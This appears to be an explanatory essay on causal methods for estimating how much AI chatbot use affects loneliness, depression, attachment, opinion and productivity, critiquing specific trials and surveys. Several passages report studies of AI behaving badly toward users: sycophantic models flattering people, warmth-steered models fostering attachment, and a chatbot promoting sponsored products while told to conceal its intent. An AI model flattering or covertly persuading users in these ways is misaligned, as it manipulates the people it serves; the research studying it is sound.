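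4. Regress the outcome on the dose and the score, usually with curved terms: E[Y | D, R] = a₀ + a₁D + a₂D² + a₃R + a₄R² + a₅DR. These coefficients have no causal meaning by themselves.
5. Pick a dose, say 20 minutes. For every person in the sample, calculate the score they would have had at 20 minutes, put that score and the dose of 20 into the equation, and average the predictions. The result is the estimate of E[Y(20)]. Repeating this for other doses traces the curve.

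The method balances only what is in X. If the survey didn't measure loneliness, the scores don't account for it, and loneliness will make the curve slope upward just as it does in the raw data. The weighted version is also sensitive to people with unlikely doses. Someone who had a 0.02 probability of having their dose counts as fifty people, so a few very unusual users can determine one end of the curve.

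### Why zero is out of reach

In the example from step 2, the score falls to 0.04 at five minutes a day and to about 0.00006 at one minute. The model is undefined at zero minutes because zero has no logarithm. A researcher can choose a different model that is defined there, but if the data include nobody at zero, its estimate for zero use will still be an extrapolation.

Researchers can still fit a curve to the observed doses and extend it to zero, but the estimate can depend heavily on the shape they choose. Suppose the average harm score is 4 at five minutes of use a day, 5 at ten minutes and 6 at twenty. A straight line fits these averages to within 0.25 points and gives a score of 3.5 at zero. A curve based on the square root of minutes fits a little better and gives 2.1. The estimated effect of ten minutes compared with none is then 1.3 points on the line and 2.8 points on the curve,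 and the only basis for choosing between them is three averages that both fit well. Both estimates could be badly wrong if there is a step between no use and any use, as in the flat-curve example at the start.

Confidence intervals don't reflect this problem, because software calculates them as if the chosen curve shape were correct. A careful researcher would draw the curve only over the range of doses at which every kind of person appears, and describe the result as the effect of more use compared with less.

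### A randomised trial with chosen minutes

The best-known study of chatbot use and loneliness is a randomised trial, but the randomisation did not produce its best-known result. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked Americans to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They enrolled 2,539 people and analysed the 981 who completed the study. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations.

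Participants all had the same daily minimum but chose how long to keep talking after that, so much of the difference in their use came from this choice, which is the part of use that personality and mood influence most. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, from 1.01 minutes for the lightest user to 27.65 for the heaviest, so no one was unexposed. The researchers dropped people who averaged fewer than ten messages a session, which removed some of the lightest users.

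Participants who used ChatGPT more had worse scores at the end of the four weeks, after adjustment for age, gender, group and earlier scores. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, loneliness was 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, emotional dependence was 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and socialising was 0.05 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. These slopes are small. The loneliness slope is about 4% of the standard deviation between participants at the start (0.77), and the dependence slope is about 14% of the standard deviation after a week of use (0.73), when dependence was first measured.

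These slopes are observational, even though the data come from a trial. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for people who arrived lonely, as far as eight questions can measure it. It doesn't account for someone whose relationship ends in the second week and who then becomes lonelier and talks to ChatGPT more. The baseline for dependence was measured after a week with the chatbot, so adjusting for it may also remove any dependence that developed in that week. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang warns against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people.

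The estimates may also be less precise than reported. The main regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, as would result from five rows per participant. If the analysis counted each person's final score five times, the true standard errors are about 2.2 times the printed ones. The link between minutes and dependence would remain clearly significant, but several of the reported differences between voice and text would not. A separate model, which accounts for repeated measurements and averages over the weeks instead of using only the last one, shows no significant differences between the groups and a slope of 0.03 for dependence.

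### Adjusting for minutes after randomisation

Fang and colleagues report that, for the same amount of use, people assigned to voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. Comparing people with the same amount of use undoes some of the randomisation.

The assigned group affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, controlling for minutes removes that part of its effect.

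Adjusting for minutes can also create an effect where there is none. Suppose half the people in each group are prone to dependence and will end the month with a dependence score of 2, while the others will end with a score of 1, regardless of which chatbot they use or for how long. In the text group, only the prone people talk for a long time, but in the voice group everyone does, because the voice is engaging. Both groups average 1.5, since neither chatbot affects dependence. But among people who talked for a long time, the text group averages 2.0, because they are all prone, and the voice group averages 1.5, so after adjustment for minutes the voice appears to protect people from dependence.

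The bias in this example runs in the same direction as the published result. The published result could still be right, since the real groups differed by less than two minutes a day. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, and ignoring minutes, avoids the problem. This gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to something whether or not a person goes along with it.

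Neither comparison shows whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because everyone in the trial had a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Who chooses the heavy doses

The companion paper to the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, shows how much people sort themselves between voice and text. OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as expressions of affection or requests for support. In a preliminary set of about 400,000 conversations, most of these cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, voice users did not clearly show more emotional cues.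 The researchers infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. Someone with only the usage records might instead conclude that voice makes people emotional.

This is a rare chance to compare an observed difference with a randomised one for the same product and similar measures. The comparison is imperfect because many people use text for work, and the trial gave most of its participants topics to discuss. Still, the observed gap was three- to tenfold and there was no clear gap in the trial, which is reason to be cautious about the rest of the platform data.

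In those data, most of the about 6,000 people who used voice heavily set off most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, but some people in the top tenth set them off in more than half. An average over all users, or a straight line fitted to them, could easily miss a harm confined to that tenth. In the trial, the statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence were among the heaviest tenths of users.

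The paper reports enough correlations to test whether people's starting level of socialising explains the link between ChatGPT use and the fall in socialising. People who socialised less at the start did go on to use ChatGPT more, but the correlation was only −0.09. Use correlated at −0.217 with the change in socialising over the month. If starting level were the confounder, adjusting for it should bring the −0.217 closer to zero. Instead, the published correlations give an adjusted figure of about −0.22, because people who started low tended to socialise slightly more by the end, as people with very low scores usually do when measured again. This rules out starting level as the explanation, which leaves events during the month, traits that the questionnaire didn't capture, or ChatGPT.

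### Depression in an emulated trial

Depression is also more common among heavier users in surveys taken at a single point in time. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used generative AI daily. The odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among daily users. Since the survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, the depression could have come first.

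Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, used repeated surveys to establish the order in which AI use and depressive outcomes occurred. Their method, target trial emulation, starts by describing the randomised trial that researchers would run if they could, including who is eligible, what the two groups do, when follow-up starts and what the outcome is. The researchers then look for people in existing data who fit each part of this description, and use weights to make the groups comparable on recorded characteristics. Much of the benefit comes from fixing a starting point, so that everything they adjust for comes before it and every outcome comes after.

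The surveys ran from June 2024 to January 2025. At baseline, 2,862 of 19,099 adults (15%) used AI at least several times a week. Only 3,109 people answered a follow-up survey. Among them, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower at follow-up than the rest on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. A search for subgroups with different effects also found nothing significant. In HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*, Perlis and his co-authors suggest that confounding may have produced the earlier cross-sectional findings.

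That is plausible, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of about 6, 30% higher odds correspond to a gap of roughly 0.9 points, which is a little above the top of the new interval. Also, the earlier gap was for daily users, while the emulated trial grouped daily users with people who used AI a few times a week.

The interval is also consistent with serious harm to a minority. Clinicians often consider a five-point change on the PHQ-9 meaningful. If nearly 12% of frequent users got worse by five points and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.59, just inside the interval. Perlis and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to vulnerable people. More than four in five participants never answered the second survey. If people who became depressed were the most likely to drop out, the weights could correct for that only through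 characteristics recorded at the start.

The emulated trial could also miss harm that occurs only in the first month of use. Participants reported how often they were already using AI, so the frequent users had started before the trial began, and any such harm would already have been in their baseline scores. To detect it, a study has to enrol people as they start using AI, and there are fewer new users each year as use spreads.

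### Loneliness in both directions

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. Repeated measurements let researchers examine whether chatbot use changes before or after loneliness does.

Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection, but feeling less connected did predict a later rise in use. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

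Folk and Dunn suggest that lonely people may turn to chatbots and become lonelier as a result. But a single question is a noisy measure, and testing two measures in two directions gives a researcher several chances to find an effect that could be due to chance. The finding that lower connection came before heavier use is the bigger problem for estimating a dose-response curve, because it means a one-off survey would show that heavy users are lonelier even if chatbots were harmless.

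If AI use affects loneliness and loneliness also affects use, ordinary regression adjustment fails. Suppose a study measures both in January, April and July. Loneliness in April influences later use, so the researcher should adjust for it as a confounder. But it may also result from use since January, and adjusting for it then removes part of the effect under study. Epidemiologists instead calculate a propensity score for each person at every wave, based on their history up to then, and weight people by the inverse of the product of these scores. This works only if the surveys record everything that affects both loneliness and use at each wave.

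### Falsification tests

Researchers can't prove that any of these studies measured every confounder, but they can work out what else would be true if a particular confounder were responsible, and then look for it. A 2026 study of programmers does this unusually thoroughly. It measures productivity, not harm, but the tests would work for either.

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. GitHub Copilot is an assistant that suggests code. The dose was the number of times a week that it made a suggestion, received a prompt or had a suggestion accepted, and the outcome was the number of completed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. The model was

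ln E[pull requests] = effect of dose level + coding time + browser time + engineer + week

The term for each engineer makes the model compare people with themselves in other weeks, so permanent differences in skill or role can't produce the gradient. The term for each week removes the effects of holidays and anything else that affects everybody at once. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of low Copilot use (1 to 41 interactions) than in weeks without it, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 41% more in weeks of high use (165 or more).

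Coding time raises the same difficulty as minutes did in the ChatGPT trial. Copilot may change how long people spend coding, so holding coding time constant hides part of its effect. But Copilot use was not randomised here, and leaving coding time out would confuse the effect of busy weeks with the effect of Copilot. Heilman and colleagues hold coding time constant, accepting that this misses part of the effect, and define their estimand as efficiency, meaning extra output for the same hours of work.

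About a third of the engineer-weeks in this study had no Copilot use, so it does include data at zero use. But those were weeks when regular users didn't use Copilot, which is different from never having started. The sample excluded engineers who never used it during the study period.

The main threat is that something about a particular week raised both Copilot use and output. The researchers tested several versions of this idea.

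| Other explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers were keener on AI in general that week | Replace the dose with use of Microsoft's Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Teams and Outlook | Almost flat, about +3% at the highest level |
| The team had a deadline | Replace the outcome with teammates' pull requests | 1% to 2% |
| The engineer was in a good spell lasting several weeks | Add the previous or the following week's Copilot use | Previous week near zero, following week slightly negative |
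| Engineers cut the same work into smaller pieces | Count only pull requests that touch seven or more files | +11%, +47% and +70% |
| The work was easier | Leave out changes to settings and documentation only | +21%, +51% and +58% |
| Engineers wrote more code and reviewed less | Replace the outcome with reviews of colleagues' code | Reviews rose too |

The first test uses a placebo treatment. A good one shares the suspected confounder with the real treatment but cannot affect the outcome. If enthusiasm for AI made some weeks productive, then asking Copilot to summarise a Word document should also predict pull requests, but it hardly does. The second test uses a placebo outcome, which the confounder would affect but the treatment could not.

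Passing a placebo or timing test rules out only confounders that would have made the test fail. Suppose an engineer spends one week on a routine feature of the kind Copilot is good at, and the next on an obscure bug. The engineer will use Copilot more in the first week, but would have produced more pull requests that week even without it. The difference in tasks has no reason to affect the engineer's use of Word or the output of teammates, and if tasks change from week to week, it won't carry over into the next week either. All three placebo and timing tests would therefore not detect it. Heilman and colleagues name easier tasks and bursts of motivation as threats they cannot exclude.

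Output may also partly determine the dose. Copilot offers suggestions as people type, so a developer sees more of them in a week of fast typing than in a week of studying a bug, even with the same hours in the editor.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret than the researchers acknowledge. They argue correctly that reviews would have fallen if engineers had merely switched from reviewing to writing. But it isn't obvious how a tool that suggests code would make people review more of their colleagues' work in the same number of hours. An engineer having a productive week would both write and review more, so the increase in reviews gives some support to that explanation.

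The timing test also applies to harm. Later use of a chatbot can't cause earlier loneliness, so if it predicts earlier loneliness, something other than the chatbot links the two. The Copilot gradient passes this test, since the engineers' use in the following week had no positive relationship with their output in the current week. The gradient between chatbot use and social connection fails it, because people in Folk and Dunn's data who felt less connected used chatbots more afterwards.

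### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to explain a result, such as the 30% higher odds of depression among daily AI users.

The calculation is easier with risks than with odds. If 24% of people who don't use AI daily have at least moderate depression, 30% higher odds among daily users mean a risk of about 29%, which is a risk ratio of 1.21. A confounder could produce this whole association even if AI has no effect on depression. For example, people who have recently lost a job or gone through a break-up might have a 40% risk of depression, and everyone else a 20% risk. If 45% of daily users and 20% of the others have had such an event, the overall risk is 0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 20% = 29% for daily users and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24% for the others.

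Many other combinations would do it too. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, summarises them in one number. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.21, the E-value is about 1.7. A hidden confounder could account for the association if it were 1.7 times as common among daily users and also multiplied the risk of depression by 1.7, beyond the factors already adjusted for. A confounder weaker in both respects could not. Losing a job or living alone could plausibly raise the risk of depression by that much. It is less clear whether either is 1.7 times as common among daily AI users, but it is plausible.

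The risk ratio of 10 in Pearce's smoking example has an E-value of 19.5. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues made essentially this argument in 1959, when some scientists suspected that a gene caused both smoking and cancer. Such a gene would have had to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody could suggest one that was. Hill's gradient was convincing partly because the underlying effect was so large, and no gradient for AI harm so far reflects an effect of nearly that size.

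Hidden confounding can also make a harmful product look safe. At the end of the emulated trial, frequent users' depression scores were 0.18 points lower than everyone else's. If frequent AI use raised scores by 1 point, frequent users would otherwise have scored 1.18 points lower than everyone else, even after weighting. AI use is more common in richer households, and richer people tend to have less depression. If the weights captured those advantages only partly, the uncaptured part could explain some of the 1.18-point difference.

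## Experiments that set the dose or remove it

A researcher who randomly assigns each person's exposure does not have to worry about hidden confounders. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, loneliness caused most of the gap in depression scores between heavy and light users. If the researcher had assigned the minutes at random, about half the people at every dose would have been lonely, and the gap would have reflected only the assistant's effect, even if nobody had measured loneliness or thought of it.

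Random assignment balances the groups only on average, but a confidence interval accounts for the chance differences that remain. With 400 people per dose, chance alone rarely makes two group averages differ by more than 0.14 standard deviations.

The result applies only to the doses and time period the researcher tested, so a month-long trial doesn't show what happens in the third year of use. Minutes of use are also hard to enforce, and participants in the ChatGPT trial described above largely chose their own. Researchers have much more control over how strongly a model shows a given behaviour.

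### Five strengths of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its user. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it processes text. Adding the vector made the model joke, confide and claim feelings, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. A multiplier, λ, set the vector's strength at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

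In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. Users could do little to change their dose. When simulated users asked for a different style ("talk to me like we're close friends"), steered models barely changed, while models given only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, with about 400 at each strength. They talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

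Relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than relationship-avoiding ones. On 100-point scales, separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) was 6.0 points higher, feeling understood was 10.3 points higher and reliance was 2.7 points higher. Attachment peaked at the moderate strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Separation distress rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

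Greater attachment did not measurably improve well-being. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals suggest that any average benefit or harm from warmth was small, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial didn't measure the effect of chatbot use itself.

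Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the model less over the month but became sadder about leaving it, which they treat as a sign of dependency. About 23% of participants fitted this profile. The share was roughly 25% with a relationship-seeking version and 21% with a relationship-avoiding one, or one more person for every 23 given the former instead of the latter. The evidence for this difference is thin, because the one-sided p-value of 0.025 implies a two-sided 95% interval of about zero to 9 percentage points. The profile also uses only the direction of each trend, so it includes someone whose liking falls from 80 to 79 while their distress rises from 20 to 21.

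Some effects appeared only after repeated use. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same five versions. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version were no more keen on AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. Among people who had daily conversations for a month, the difference between the warm and cold versions was 5.8 points.

### Testing only the upper half

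Even a perfectly randomised trial can show an effect in the wrong direction if it covers too little of the range of doses. The figures below come from an invented curve, 7λ − 4λ² − 4λ³, which peaks at λ = 0.5. Its two warm versions average 6 points higher than its two cold ones, the same difference as for separation distress in the real trial.

| Strength (λ) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
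| Separation distress compared with the unsteered model | −7 | −4 | 0 | +2 | −1 |

A straight line fitted to all five values of λ rises by 3.6 points per unit of λ, but a line fitted to only the last three (0, 0.5 and 1) falls by 1 point. Researchers who tested only those three would conclude that warmth slightly reduces attachment or, with 400 people per group, that it makes no difference. A company that acted on this might make its model warmer, although making it colder would have reduced attachment far more.

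The reversal doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Kirk and colleagues estimated a positive coefficient for λ and negative ones for λ² and λ³. Any curve with these signs that peaks at exactly 0.5 is lower at 1 than at 0. If the real peak is a little further to the right, the line through the upper half could rise, but much less steeply than the line through the whole range.

Commercial models may soon cover only the upper half of the dose range. In the same paper, the researchers graded 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of 0.28. If this trend continues, a study that compares users of the most and least relationship-seeking commercial models could get the sign of the effect wrong even without confounding.

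The steering vector changes sycophancy as well as warmth. Llama's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so the trial estimates the combined effect of warmth and sycophancy.

### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants given a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

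Participants usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, with a score of 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

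The preference for human advice was one of four primary outcomes. The other three (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above others) showed no significant difference. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, although the researchers listed it in advance. These results are reasonable evidence of a small shift in how people see their relationships, but they don't show that people withdrew from those relationships.

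The trial had only one level of sycophancy above neutral, so it can't show whether half as much sycophancy would have half the effect. The peak in the warmth trial is a reason not to assume that it would. Users outside a trial also influence their own dose. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

The group without a chatbot is of limited use as a comparison because it completed only the first and last surveys. The two significant results come from weekly measures, so they can't be compared with results from people who had no study chatbot. The design also didn't stop that group from using their own AI assistants. As AI use spreads, trials with a "no AI" group increasingly measure the effect of extra AI use rather than of any use at all.

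### What the assistant replaces

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the effect of chatbot use depends on what the person would have done otherwise. One of the essay's examples is a set of experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. People who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot ended up more certain that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people who discussed one with a non-sycophantic chatbot. In one experiment, however, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people would otherwise have consulted anyone like that, and many would have called a friend, who might have flattered them just as much as the sycophantic chatbot did.

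Suppose that 60% of people apologise after discussing a quarrel with a neutral chatbot, 48% after a sycophantic chatbot, 45% after a friend and 40% after brooding alone. The sycophantic chatbot reduces apologies by 12 percentage points compared with the neutral one, but increases them by 3 points compared with a friend and by 8 compared with brooding. If 70 of every 100 users would otherwise have called a friend and 30 would have brooded, the sycophantic chatbot increases apologies by 4.5 points overall.

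Tappin says the last figure is the right one for anyone asking how chatbots affect individuals and society. That seems correct, but a company choosing between two versions of its model needs the 12-point figure, because its customers will use one or the other.

In loneliness trials, the measured effect of a chatbot depends on the control group. In one trial that Tappin describes, fifteen minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as fifteen minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts did not reduce participants' loneliness. The chatbot therefore had a benefit compared with YouTube but not compared with a stranger. The study did not include time with friends.

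The same issue affects the trials of warmth and sycophancy. In the warmth trial, people who spent a month discussing emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have cost people a benefit without directly harming them. That explanation is plausible, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomise who joined which study. The neutral chatbot in the sycophancy trial was artificial too, because Ibrahim and colleagues had to pass its replies through a second step to remove leftover affirmation. Ordinary users wouldn't get such a chatbot by default.

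*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games, a control activity without AI. It found no overall effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the effects in the sycophancy trial were half that size. Word games control for screen time, but they represent what the chatbot replaces only for people who would otherwise have played them.

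Choosing a realistic control therefore requires data on what people gave up when they started using chatbots. Those data will become outdated because mass adoption also changes the alternatives, an effect that a trial of a few thousand people can't reproduce.

### Doses of persuasion

In many persuasion experiments, the control group also talks to an AI, but about a neutral subject. The difference between the groups is then the effect of the persuasion, separate from any effect of using AI. This design works however common AI use becomes.

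*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by about 10. Conversations across the experiments averaged nine minutes.

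The content of the conversation also affected persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasive strategies. An instruction to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. This association is weaker evidence than the comparison between instructions, because the researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, and the strategies differed in other ways.

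Post-training affected persuasion more than model size did. Ten times as much computation in initial training was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. A company could therefore change its users' dose of persuasion considerably with an update they might not notice.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cut the dose of information by making the AI write like a human debater. Its messages shrank from 294 words to 55, and each took about 90 seconds to arrive instead of less than one second. The number of turns hardly changed, but checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive.

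That is 0.17 points for each claim removed, little more than half the slope in the earlier experiments. The gap could be due to different models and issues, or to each additional claim adding less persuasion as the number of claims grows. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, which is how the researchers plotted it, these figures imply about 2.6 points for every doubling, so going from five claims to ten would add as much as going from 37 to 74. The cap on speed and length also made conversations less enjoyable and left people feeling less understood, so the reduction in claims may not explain the whole drop.

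Evidence on the length of conversations is weaker. In the 2025 experiment *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, participants reported after each of five turns how far they accepted the argument. In ordinary conversations, acceptance rose early and then levelled off. But the researchers did not randomise the number of turns, and opinion after turn three of a five-turn conversation may differ from opinion after a three-turn conversation.

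Repeated conversations matter more for everyday use, because the effects of a single one fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Suppose each monthly conversation moves opinion by 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The shift just after each conversation would eventually settle near 17 points, but it would never exceed 10 if repeated arguments added nothing new. *Talk2AI* (2026) gave people weekly conversations on the same topic for four weeks, but it randomised which of four models they spoke to, not the number of conversations, so its randomisation doesn't separate the effect of four conversations from that of one.

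The shape of the curve also depends on the outcome. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. In their second experiment, conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points on average. The information strategy was among the best of eight at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Across the fifteen conditions of the first experiment, effects on attitudes and on signing were practically uncorrelated (0.05). That low correlation may partly reflect noise in the estimated effects on signing, but noise doesn't explain the information strategy's poor result, because the strategies differed by more than would be expected by chance.

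*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested several levels of promotion while people chose a product. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored one. About 22% did so when a search page gave sponsored products better placement, 27% when a chatbot did, and 61% when the chatbot actively promoted them. More than half still chose a sponsored product when the researchers warned them that the chatbot would promote certain products, and 41% did when the chatbot was told to conceal its intent. Concealment may have forced the chatbot to promote less, so these conditions don't form a scale from weak to strong.

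All these participants were paid to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. If a chatbot moves the opinions of people who talk to it by 10 points, but only 2% of voters would talk to it, average opinion moves by 0.2 points. A trial can estimate the 10-point effect very precisely without showing how many voters would talk to the chatbot.

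### Two weeks without an assistant

A deactivation experiment randomly assigns existing users to stop using AI for a time. This creates the zero-dose group that the usage data lack.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment at Stanford University with 625 American ChatGPT users. They assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked each user's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes conversations from all their devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

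Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. The fourteen-day group also reported more social support and more in-person contact. The difference in the number of daily interactions grew over the two weeks. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

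Zhao and colleagues suggest that people ask an assistant for things they would once have asked each other for, and so lose that contact. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the written answers in the fourteen-day group mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. A statistical analysis of whether time spent socialising explained the fall in loneliness is suggestive at best, because the researchers did not randomise socialising.

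The effect was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it didn't vary with how long they used ChatGPT each day. This resembles the flat-curve example at the start, where any regular use did the full harm and extra minutes added nothing. But everyone in the study used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, and daily time was self-reported, so random error could have hidden a real difference. The comparison by account age isn't causal, because the study randomized who stopped using AI, not who joined early. Early adopters may, for example, have had more friends to call.

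At the end of the two weeks, 85.9% of the fourteen-day group completed the survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day control group. Money may explain the difference, since the bonus for complying was $80 in the first group and $5.71 in the second. If people whose social lives had improved were the most likely to abandon a poorly paid survey, the control group would look lonelier than it was. In a simple comparison at the end of the study, the whole effect would disappear if the extra 11.7% who left the control group had been 0.73 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. That is a large gap, but even a gap half that size would halve the effect. The researchers' main analysis also used earlier surveys, and a version that gave more weight to the kinds of people who dropped out produced similar results.

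Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group avoided AI for their whole assigned period. The published effect is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who lapsed. If those people got no benefit, the effect of stopping for the whole period would be about −0.12. The researchers could verify that participants abstained from ChatGPT, but they would have known about use of a rival assistant on a phone only if the participant admitted it.

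Two weeks after access returned, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. The fourteen-day group said they were using AI much less than the control group, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. People who have just given something up for a study may overstate how much they have changed. Loneliness was also self-reported, and every participant knew whether they had stopped using AI.

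The sample was also selective. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find their 625 participants, and accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week. Someone who would demand $200, perhaps because they depend on the assistant emotionally or at work, could not take part. The experiment therefore provides the least evidence about the people most likely to be dependent. They might gain more from stopping, because the assistant has displaced more of their social life, or they might find two weeks without it miserable.

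### Quitting and never having started

A deactivation experiment compares people who stop using an AI assistant with people who continue. The effect of having adopted the assistant is the difference between people who continue and the same people if they had never started. The two differences are equal only if stopping returns people to the state they would have been in had they never started. The invented averages below show three ways stopping might not do this.

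| Outcome | Never started | Still using | Stopped two weeks ago | Effect of stopping | Effect of having adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided writing score | 70 | 60 | 61 | +1 | −10 |
| Calmness score | 50 | 50 | 45 | −5 | 0 |
| Evenings with friends in a month | 6 | 4 | 8 | +4 | −2 |

Writing skill has declined over years of use, and two weeks of practice restores only a tenth of the loss, so the experiment makes a serious harm look trivial. The assistant has had no effect on users' calmness, but losing it upsets them, so the experiment makes it look beneficial. People who suddenly give up the assistant spend more evenings with friends than they would if they had never used it, because giving up a habit prompts them to make an extra effort.

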